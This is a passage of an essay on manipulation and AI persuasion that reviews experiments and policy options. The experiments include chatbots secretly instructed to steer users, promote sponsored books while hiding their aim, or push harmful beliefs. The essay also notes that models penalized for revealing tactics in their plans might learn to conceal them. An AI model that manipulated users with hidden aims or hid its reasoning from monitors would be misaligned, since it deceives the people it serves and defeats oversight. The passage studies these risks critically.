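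On the mistake account, recognizing an influence keeps it from being manipulative only if the recognition prevents the mistake. The aunt who buys the castle to cheer up her niece, knowing exactly how the scene works, has made no mistake, so nobody has manipulated her. Her brother-in-law may understand the scene nearly as well and still make the mistake of spending money he had promised himself he would save.

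| Account | What depends on the listener | Does Mike manipulate Janice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Whether she is aware of the influence or could easily become aware | No, because she knows what he is doing |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Only what would count as showing her a reason | Klenk says yes, but Mike may think he is giving her a reason |
| Lack of respect for reflection (Sunstein) | Her capacity to think the choice over | Probably yes |
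| The manipulator's standards (Noggle, 1996) | Nothing, beyond what the manipulator believes about her | No, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate |
| Objective standards (Hanna) | Whether the influence makes her reasoning worse | Yes, if her guilt is excessive |
| Falling short against her interest (Barnhill) | What is good for her | Yes |
| Inducing mistakes (Noggle, 2025) | Whether she makes a mistake | Yes, if her guilt is misplaced or she gives in against her better judgment |

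Only the covertness thesis makes the verdict depend directly on whether the listener recognizes the influence. On several other accounts, the verdict depends on the listener in some different way, so someone can reject the thesis and still consider whether the listener is a child or an adult.

Shlomo Cohen, in another book from 2025, doubts that manipulation has a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many features it shares with the clearest cases. These features include lack of transparency and exploiting a psychological weakness. The father's awareness would make the fox less manipulative towards him, but it wouldn't settle whether the fox is manipulative. This view fits the examples better than any of the definitions does, but it is less useful to a studio that wants to know before release whether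 its game is legal.

### Influence that nobody notices and nobody minds

People also miss plenty of innocent influence. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may be unaware of what she does for him, but she isn't trying to hide it, so nobody would call her manipulative. The covertness thesis is consistent with this, because Susser and colleagues require that the persuader intends the influence to be hidden.

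A nurse who does intend to influence the patient is a slightly harder case. Suppose she dims the lights and lowers her voice to calm a frightened man, and he never notices why he feels calmer. She would happily tell him if he asked, and the dim lights would work just as well afterwards. The friends who posted the articles about alcohol, by contrast, had a plan that depended on the drinker not knowing its purpose.

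Sometimes a person can't avoid influencing a choice. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, conclude that deliberately picking the more persuasive wording isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway car but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The surgeon can give her patient both figures. One has to come first, but she needn't choose the order to get the answer she wants.

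Parents influence toddlers all day in ways the toddlers don't notice. A father who pretends the toothbrush is a train and his daughter's mouth is a tunnel gets her to brush for a reason she couldn't yet understand. This is manipulation under Klenk's definition, because the father cares that she has a reason to brush but not whether the game reveals it to her. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. Susser and colleagues similarly find it plausibly manipulative for cafeterias to put healthy food at eye level, but think the benefit may justify it. Most parents would be surprised to hear the toothbrush game called manipulation, and it may be better to say that influence of this kind isn't manipulative. Nobody in this debate wants to stop the father, so the practical result is the same either way.

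Like the studio, he uses a character and a story to influence a child who doesn't know what the story is for. But he chose the train to get her teeth clean, and he will be there to explain when she is old enough to ask. The studio chose the fox because it sold castles, and it gets $4.99 whether or not the castle does her any good. A rule against influencing small children in ways they can't recognize would forbid what both of them do, while a rule against exploiting children's inexperience for money would forbid only what the studio does.

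## How strong is persuasion by AI, and how often do people recognize it?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, chatbots changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. People nearly always knew when they were talking to a chatbot, but they often missed what it was meant to get them to do. Researchers have to measure strength and recognition separately, because one is a poor predictor of the other. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, few people noticed that the ordinary search engine ranked sponsored books first, and the ranking barely affected what they chose.

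### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of paid human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

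The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were the best of 1,154 ordinary people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

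| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, beyond the non-political chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older ChatGPT-4o. On average they moved people about 13 points. The best human, a coached debater, moved them an estimated 9.9 points. The estimates for individual humans are rough because few held more than about 25 conversations, but they show no sign of an exceptional persuader hidden by the averages.

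In a further experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the change didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore matters most when the listener acts at once, such as by donating or buying an ice castle.

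AI's lead over humans in persuasion is fairly new. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. A debate experiment with 900 participants provided one of the early signs of an advantage. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading that person than a human debater without such information.

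### Why the chatbots won

Before the contest with debaters, Hackenburg led a study of what makes a model persuasive, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that a model's size mattered far less than its instructions and its post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of information, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same instruction to the chatbots that faced the debaters.

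Chatbots can provide a lot of information quickly. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the chatbots averaged 294 words in under a second. To see how much this mattered, the researchers slowed some of the chatbots to the debaters' pace and cut their messages to about the same length. AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

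The slower chatbots made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants thought these chatbots' arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Ratings of how well the chatbot understood them fell only about half as much, so the slower chatbots seem to have lost more information than rapport. Across the groups of humans and chatbots, the number of claims also predicted how much each group changed people's views. Counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction, so false claims seem to have helped persuade people too.

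This is good evidence that the volume of writing gave AI its advantage, but weaker evidence that the number of claims did, because slowing the chatbots changed the length, speed and content of their messages together. The coached debaters made 54% more claims than before and gained only about one point, which could be chance. But they started with so few claims that they still made far fewer than the unrestricted chatbots.

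All these conversations were in text. Nobody knows how a chatbot would compare with a face-to-face canvasser, who can smile, listen and look trustworthy. There is a little evidence that AI can persuade people by voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke aloud with a language model and changed their views more than a control group did. But they could also read a transcript on the screen, and the study had no human persuader for comparison.

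### Telling a chatbot to manipulate

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted their chatbots to be informative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has a secret goal and is told to manipulate people. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. A third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

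In half of the chatbot conversations, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear, and in the other half it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up. The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those whose first opinion went against the secret goal.

| Topic | Slanted cards | Gemini with a secret goal | Gemini with a secret goal and manipulative tactics |
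|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

People also acted on their new opinions. In the investment study, about 60% of those who talked to either version of Gemini put bonus money into the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

Outside health, instructing Gemini to manipulate people did little to make it more persuasive. In the policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of messages containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but that version changed about as many minds as the one that simply argued for its side. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt than in those without. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

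Akbulut and colleagues can't fully explain why the health results are an exception. They suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stilted on medical subjects, and that the cards in that study, presented as reviews by other users, were unusually convincing. Because every comparison is with cards, the experiment shows how much more persuasive conversation is than reading, but not whether Gemini manipulates people better than a person does.

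### People usually know it's an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people rarely mistake an ordinary chatbot for a human, even without a label. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to guess whether they were talking to an AI, but participants rated slower chatbots as more human than fast ones, so they probably recognized some of the chatbots by their speed.

Knowing that the speaker is a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, though a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI couldn't hold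 an opinion or had a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. AI labels made no such difference in other experiments, so the effect may be limited to conversations in which people would otherwise enjoy an argument.

### Far fewer notice a hidden aim

People can know they are talking to an AI without knowing that it is trying to sell them something. The best figures on this come from the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. After participants chose a book, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books it favoured.

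The published results show what share of people noticed any bias in the two chatbots that actively persuaded. The share for the search engine and the neutral chatbot can be estimated from the accuracy scores. Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
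|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them first | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% |

With the chatbot that hid its aim, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance, yet they were barely more suspicious of it than of the search engine. Some people will say a shopping site is biased whether or not it is, so even 14.6% may overstate how many recognized this chatbot's bias. Most of the books named by people who did notice a bias were in fact sponsored. This suggests that people usually missed the bias because it never occurred to them that the chatbot might have an aim of its own.

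To avoid notice, the chatbots that hid their aim also promoted the sponsored books less, and their success rate fell by about 20 percentage points. Of the three chatbots that gave no warning, the most persuasive was also the one people noticed most.

Chatbots with hidden aims can also change people's beliefs in conversations about personal problems. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. A lonely person might get a chatbot secretly instructed to make people more dependent on AI, or one instructed to encourage healthier ways of coping. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the belief it favoured. Participants rated how manipulative the chatbot seemed, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many detected the hidden aim.

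Two trained readers rated a small sample of the conversations from 1 to 5 on how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim. Conversations with a hidden aim averaged 4.54, and neutral ones averaged 1.42. Readers who know what to look for can therefore recognize the aim in a transcript, even if someone asking for advice about loneliness doesn't.

The DeepMind experiment gives an indirect measure of recognition. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 whether Gemini had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". It never had, because it was instructed to argue for one side, but the average rating in the policy study was 3.7 when Gemini was not told to use manipulative tactics and 3.5 when it was. Participants in the health study rated it only about 2.5, and it persuaded them least. They may have recognized that it was one-sided, or they may just have found it dull,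 since they also complained that it repeated itself.

### Tactics are harder still to spot

The chatbots in the book experiment praised the sponsored books, but Salvi and colleagues found that people's choices tracked two other behaviors more closely. The chatbots attached warnings and caveats to the other books, and made them sound dull. They rarely invented facts. People trying to catch a biased shopping assistant would probably look for excessive praise rather than for caveats and dull descriptions of the alternatives.

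Suppose the father asks a shopping chatbot to recommend a game for his daughter. The chatbot writes two warm paragraphs about the fox game, mentions that some parents find the second game repetitive, and gives the third a single dull line. Every sentence could be true, so to spot the tactic he would have to compare how the chatbot treated all three games and know enough about the other two to realize what it had left out.

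False claims are about as hard to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues used automated fact-checking of the political conversations to compare how often each persuader was wrong with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up". The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. People felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Checking the claims would have been hard work, since a typical chatbot conversation contained about one every 23 seconds.

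Even trained readers often disagree about which tactic a message uses. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two trained readers who reliably found the hidden aims gave the same tactic label to only 55% of messages. When Akbulut and colleagues had people judge a few difficult messages for signs of manipulation, experts and laypeople agreed no more often than chance would predict. A rule that depends on whether the listener can identify the tactic would therefore need an agreed way to establish which tactic was used.

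### What would superhuman persuasion require?

In October 2023, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Tadepalli reproduces. Whether AI has already achieved this depends on what "superhuman persuasion" means.

Chatbots are superhuman persuaders in short text conversations between strangers, if that means doing better on average than the best available humans. The main objection is that a superhuman persuader should win under comparable conditions. No human can type 294 words in a second, and with equal time and length the chatbots only tied with the coached debaters. But the result at full speed is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to worry about real chatbots, because they don't wait a minute and a half before replying. The slowed version helps show where the advantage comes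 from.

A more demanding test is whether AI can persuade people who resist. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. AI's lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable. However, someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale would count as a convert, and the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. We can infer little from these experiments about people who would close the window, or whose friends, faith or job depend on not changing their minds.

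For a rule that depends on what the listener can recognize, the most important kind of persuasion is by methods that nobody can identify. The evidence doesn't show that AI persuades this way. If the chatbots had an unidentified technique, they should have beaten humans who made as many claims as they did. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimate was 0.9 points in AI's favour or 1.4 points in the humans' favour, depending on which conversations they included. That leaves little for an unidentified technique to explain, though the number of claims could be a proxy for some other quality that nobody measured.

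Shen and colleagues ran nine automated measures of manipulation, persuasiveness and honesty on their conversations, and compared the scores with how much each person's belief had changed. Eight were practically unrelated to the change, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. So researchers can name the tactics in a conversation and still have little idea whether they changed the person's belief. The measures may miss something important about the messages. The same message may also affect different people differently, which would be true of human persuasion too.

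These experiments also can't rule out that a future system will find such methods. Most of the models followed instructions to be informative or to use tactics researchers had already named. A chatbot trained directly on what changes minds or sells products might learn less familiar tactics. The tests are also somewhat out of date. The newest models in the contest with debaters and canvassers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and developers have since released stronger ones. In October, Linch (2026) wrote in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that it was surprisingly hard to know how persuasive the latest systems were, or even those from three months earlier.

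### Is it only speed and scale?

Sceptics accept most of the laboratory results but doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, and he finds no evidence of them. He says AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that influencing people in the real world may be harder than the experiments suggest.

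Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. Few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them. Messages also differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more. On this view, AI's advantages are that it can talk to any number of people at once, for any length of time, and keep supplying facts. Personal tailoring had only a small effect in the study of 76,977 people, less than many people fear.

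The argument is stronger for politics than for shopping. A campaign has to get the attention of people who would rather be doing something else, whereas a shopper asks the chatbot what to buy. The lack of visible effects is also weaker evidence in shopping. If most people in an experiment didn't notice a chatbot promoting books, customers of a real shop are unlikely to report it.

If the sceptics are right that AI wins mainly through volume, then an adult discussing housing policy with a chatbot that openly takes a side knows, unlike the five-year-old with the fox, that it is a machine, which view it is arguing for, and that it is giving him reasons. A listener-relative norm would permit almost everything that made the chatbots better than the debaters. That is the right result if the reasons are good. But the norm would also permit large numbers of false claims, because he can recognize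 the persuasion without recognizing which claims are false. If the norm also required him to be able to spot the false claims, it would forbid a lot of human campaigning too.

Hidden advertising is different, because the shopper doesn't know what the chatbot is trying to do. A listener-relative norm would forbid it even if the chatbot used no superhuman technique. A human shop assistant on a secret commission could disparage rival products in the same way.

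The shopping results also suggest that companies might respond to such a norm by disclosing that their chatbots are promoting products. The chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels still persuaded more than half of its customers, a much larger share than the one that hid its aim. A company that switched from the hidden version to the labelled one would comply more fully with the norm and steer more people to the books it was paid to promote.

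## What rule fits a persuader whose methods no listener can recognize?

Suppose the father hurts his knee and asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. The chatbot advises six months of exercises first. The advice is sound and draws on more studies than he could read in a year. The chatbot opens with the most reassuring finding because, in training, replies that opened this way kept people exercising longer. He doesn't notice the order, and neither would anyone else who saw only this reply.

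A rule that depends on recognition could allow influence that nobody recognizes. Few legislatures would write such a rule on purpose, but a regulator who acts only on complaints applies it in practice, because people don't complain about what they haven't noticed. This gives the most skilled persuaders the most freedom. The regulator would warn a company whose chatbot sells knee operations with clumsy flattery, but would take no action against one whose chatbot flatters too subtly for customers to notice.

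The rule could instead forbid all influence that listeners can't recognize. That would stop the imperceptible salesman, but also the reassuring advice about the knee and a good deal of honest teaching. A maths teacher may order her questions so that the class seems to discover a theorem by itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks whether the tooth fairy is real. It recommends replying that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. The rule would forbid this reply because the child won't recognize the evasion, but few parents would want it banned.

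### Advice that nobody can check

Someone might defend the ban by distinguishing what the father can't check from what he can't recognize. He can't check the studies, but he knows that a chatbot is advising him to exercise. On this view, the advice would be lawful and only the reassuring order would be a problem.

But experts influence people largely by choosing what to tell them. To know whether the chatbot chose fairly among two hundred studies, the father would have to know the ones it left out, and if he knew those, he would hardly need the chatbot. A ban on influence he can't recognize would cover most expert advice unless it exempted the selection of facts, which is where a dishonest adviser does the most damage.

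Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) offer a solution in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and which the company uses in training. They accept that people can reasonably rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without verifying what it tells them, but only if the source is reliable and people's trust in it depends on that reliability.

This moves the question from the message to its source. The father doesn't need to understand why the first sentence reassured him, but if the chatbot is often wrong about knees, he needs a way to find out. He can check a surgeon through licensing boards, second opinions and the experience of earlier patients. His own confidence in the chatbot is weaker evidence, because a very able persuader could win trust it doesn't deserve, so someone other than the listener has to check how reliable it is.

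### Where the comparison with children fails

Parents often influence small children in ways the children can't recognize, and this is easier to accept because the children will grow old enough to recognize them. A father might pretend his daughter's toothbrush is a train to get her to brush her teeth. At fifteen, she can ask him why he did it and tell him if she minded. Adults can't expect to grow into understanding an AI's methods in the same way.

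Children also have adults to write rules for them, but if no human recognizes a system's methods, regulators can be persuaded without noticing, like everyone else. An official who asks a chatbot to summarize the case for regulating chatbots is in much the same position as the father with his knee.

In other respects adults are far better placed than children, because they can pool what they know, hire specialists, run experiments and go to court. Nobody can taste a harmful amount of lead in tap water, but laboratories can measure it, and a water company would be unlikely to escape blame by arguing that its customers hadn't noticed. Researchers can likewise show that a chatbot changed people's choices when hardly any of them noticed, as Salvi and colleagues did with sponsored books. Adults can also protect themselves in advance, for example by asking their bank to hold any purchase they make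 after eleven at night.

The comparison also fails because the father may decide what his daughter sees only as the person responsible for her, and nobody has that authority over all adults. An official who decided which arguments were too persuasive for adults would be doing what Justice McIntyre feared in *Irwin Toy*. This is a reason to regulate what persuaders do and leave adults free to hear what they like. Lawmakers and developers have five main options: limits on methods, disclosure tests, tools that help listeners, duties that grow with the gap in ability between persuader and listener, and outside tests of how a system affects people.

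### Limits on methods

A rule can list the methods a persuader may use. Askell and colleagues write that Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, make well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Claude may not bribe people into believing something or use techniques that exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. A separate rule against deception forbids misleading people through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

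The EU's AI Act bans certain techniques rather than listing permitted ones. A list of banned techniques may let through a method that nobody has named yet, whereas a list of permitted ones rules it out.

The fox's plea would fail Anthropic's test because it appeals to pity, which is a reason to buy the castle only if his friends are really stuck there. The aunt might object that this is obviously a story. Askell and colleagues do exempt performances from their honesty rules, but only when both speakers know that the words aren't sincere. The aunt knows this about the fox's words and the girl doesn't, so if Claude supplied them, the same sentence would be a performance for the aunt and a sincere falsehood for the girl. Even a code about the persuader's methods therefore depends, in this case, on what the listener knows.

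Those honesty rules also cover only Claude's own assertions. If the studio asked Claude to write forty versions of the plea for the studio to use, the request would fall under Anthropic's more general guidance on avoiding harm. Claude would then have to weigh several considerations, including how vulnerable the affected people are.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on whose purpose the model serves. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids a model from ever steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or leaving out viewpoints. An agenda that a business gives the model does not count as the model's own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI adds that the user may not know about the instruction.

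| Situation | Claude | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a one-sided argument | May write it, perhaps with a caveat | May usually write it |
| A shop wants its own products promoted | May promote them, but without deceptive tactics that could harm users | May promote them |
| A business wants one side of a political question | May usually comply, within Anthropic's other rules | May comply, even if the user doesn't know |
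| The model's maker would profit from a sale | Shouldn't favour Anthropic's interests when helping users | May not pursue revenue for OpenAI |

OpenAI also promises not to allow the use of its models for manipulation at scale, and its usage policies forbid some intentional deception. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. But OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. Anthropic's limits, at least on paper, apply more fully when a shop uses the model in its chatbot.

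Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Enforcing a limit on methods also requires deciding which method a reply used, and trained readers often disagree about that. Such limits also do little about the number of factual claims a chatbot makes. Chatbots seem to have beaten the debaters by making far more of them, and sharing evidence is the first method on Anthropic's permitted list.

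### Would the influence survive an explanation?

Askell and colleagues also suggest a test for cases that a list doesn't settle. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, that is a warning sign of manipulation.

The test avoids the dilemma because it depends on how the listener would react if he knew about the method, so he doesn't have to recognize it himself. If the chatbot told the father that it had put the good news first to help him stick to his exercises, he probably wouldn't mind. He would mind more if he learned that the fox had waited until eleven at night because he tends to give in at that hour.

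The two parts of the test catch different people. Adams drank in front of Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, to win a promotion. He was comfortable with her knowing what he was up to, but she had every reason to be upset about it. The second part therefore catches open pressure like his, which the covertness thesis doesn't count as manipulation.

The first part is less useful for an AI than for a person. A salesman's embarrassment about explaining his methods is a sign that he knows he is doing wrong, but a company could train a chatbot to explain anything cheerfully. People's likely resentment is a better guide because outsiders can check it. A regulator could describe the fox's timing to a thousand parents and ask how they would feel.

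But the regulator would first have to know about the timing. A model that has learned from sales figures which phrases work may be unable to explain accurately why they work. Its explanation might be that it gave the customer the relevant facts, which would be true and would upset nobody. The answer also depends on how detailed the description is. The same test of forty foxes could be described as "We tested several versions to see which players liked" or as "we kept the version that small children found hardest to refuse".

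People sometimes resent honest influence too. A man who complains to a chatbot about his sleep may be annoyed to learn that it brought up his drinking on purpose, though a good doctor would have done the same. Askell and colleagues call their test a heuristic and its result a red flag. The test is much more defensible as a reason to examine a case more closely than as a definition of manipulation.

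### Software that points out the tactics

Listeners might do better with software that explains the influence as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such an interface and tested it with 488 people in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions for someone who asked about managing money.

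About half the participants got help from an interface called DISARM after the chatbot's third reply. It tagged manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a participant clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and described its hidden aim. It also counted the tactics and aims so far in a summary styled like a nutrition label.

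Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of a hundred towards the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. That is a larger reduction than chatbot warnings achieved in earlier experiments. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so it isn't clear whether naming the tactics caused the reduction. The interface also revealed the chatbot's aim, and learning the aim has helped people resist before.

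DISARM also had information it wouldn't have in ordinary use. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming its tactic and aim, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried labelling 100 replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, which is close to chance.

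A developer can often read such plans even though its customers can't, and Smith and colleagues suggest using them to stop a manipulative reply before anyone sees it. This could work well as long as the plans reveal the model's tactics. If a developer penalized plans that mentioned flattery, the model might learn to flatter people without mentioning it in its plans. DISARM was also limited to a list of 17 known tactics, so it couldn't have labelled a new one.

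Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment doesn't show how DISARM would affect honest advice. If it wrongly tagged the reassuring finding about knees, the father might choose to have the operation. Even people who had the interface showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they would do better to leave.

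### Does later approval count?

People who learn how a chatbot influenced them often don't mind. Most readers in the sponsored-book experiment kept the book they had chosen. If later approval makes influence acceptable, a company can defend itself by pointing to satisfied customers. But a system that can change what people want may also change what they approve of.

The DISARM experiment has some evidence of this. At the end, Smith and colleagues told all the participants about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had talked to the chatbot without DISARM still rated the advice higher on all five questions. Some of their remaining approval was probably left over from the manipulation, though DISARM's labels may also have made the other group harsher than the advice deserved.

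Approval is evidence of good influence only if people would be less likely to give it after bad influence. Suppose a chatbot steers 50 people into a good pension and 50 into a bad one. If 45 in each group later say they are glad, their approval doesn't help anyone tell the pensions apart. If 45 are glad about the good pension and only 15 about the bad one, approval is three times as likely after good advice, so it is evidence that the advice was good.

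A person's approval of how they were persuaded is more likely to be informative when they have spent time away from the persuader, know what it did, and have heard from someone else. The effects of a single political conversation mostly wear off within months, so a person can look back on it with some detachment. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night has no such time away. A grown woman's approval of her upbringing is informative because teachers, friends and books could have turned her against it, but it would be less informative if they had taken their views from her parents.

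Approval given in advance avoids the problem. A man who asks a chatbot to talk him out of smoking has agreed to the influence before it could affect his judgment. OpenAI permits most persuasion on request, and one of its examples is a user who says that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind. That user has agreed only to hear arguments, so a chatbot that used his loneliness to win him over would go beyond his request.

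### Duties that grow with the gap in ability

English judges considered later approval in *Allcard v Skinner* in 1887. A woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given most of her property to its head. Members weren't allowed to seek advice from outsiders without permission. About six years after leaving, she asked for what remained of the property. The Court of Appeal found no improper pressure beyond the sisterhood's own rules, but held that she could have recovered the money if she had asked sooner. She lost because she had waited for years after she was free to take advice. The judges gave much more weight to her behavior after she left than to her willingness while she was under the influence.

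Persuasion by methods the listener can't recognize is a classic problem in the law of undue influence, which lets courts undo gifts and contracts that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. In modern English law, a claimant can start by showing that she trusted the other party to guide her and that ordinary motives don't easily explain the transaction. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client, courts presume the trust. The other party then has to show that the claimant acted freely, often by pointing to independent advice. The doctrine is well suited to persuaders whose methods nobody can identify, because the claimant doesn't have to say what method was used and the party that knows more has to explain the transaction.

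Fiduciary duty, the loyalty that trustees and lawyers owe to the people they act for, takes away the motive as well. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him give up the benefit to the child, without finding that he had committed fraud. A court can rarely discover how hard a trustee tried to get a lease for somebody else, but it can make sure that he gains nothing by failing.

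If a chatbot's maker owed such a duty, it couldn't secretly take a commission on what the chatbot recommended. That would have ruled out the sponsored books without anybody having to notice a bias. OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. In an example in its Model Spec, a user who is short of money asks about paying for ChatGPT, and the recommended reply is that the free plan may be enough. But shops also use chatbots, and nobody expects a shop assistant to be as loyal as a trustee. The law would have to distinguish advisers from sellers, probably by which one the customer could reasonably have thought he was talking to.

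Duties under existing law depend on trust and dependence, not on how persuasive someone is. Lawmakers could add a measure of persuasiveness. A company whose chatbot did no better in tests than a leaflet would have few duties. If the chatbot outdid professional canvassers, the company might have to record what it had trained the system to maximize and explain results that heavily favoured its own interests. Medicine has a similar difference, since surgeons have more duties than people who write health leaflets. One could object that the rule punishes a good teacher for being good, but nobody sees surgeons' extra duties as a penalty for their skill.

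The legal remedies work best when someone has paid money, since a court can order a payment returned but can't undo a vote. Independent advice also protects people less if the adviser consults the same chatbot. A model may also serve more than one party. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany thinks Anthropic's document avoids possible conflicts between Claude's expected loyalty to the company and its commitment to an environment people can trust. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to favour Anthropic when it helps users, but they do want it to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, whereas a trustee isn't allowed to weigh his own finances against a child's interests.

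A duty of loyalty also doesn't restrict how a chatbot persuades. A perfectly loyal chatbot might frighten the father into doing his exercises because they are good for him. The duty therefore needs to be paired with some limit on methods.

### Sending the most persuasive reply

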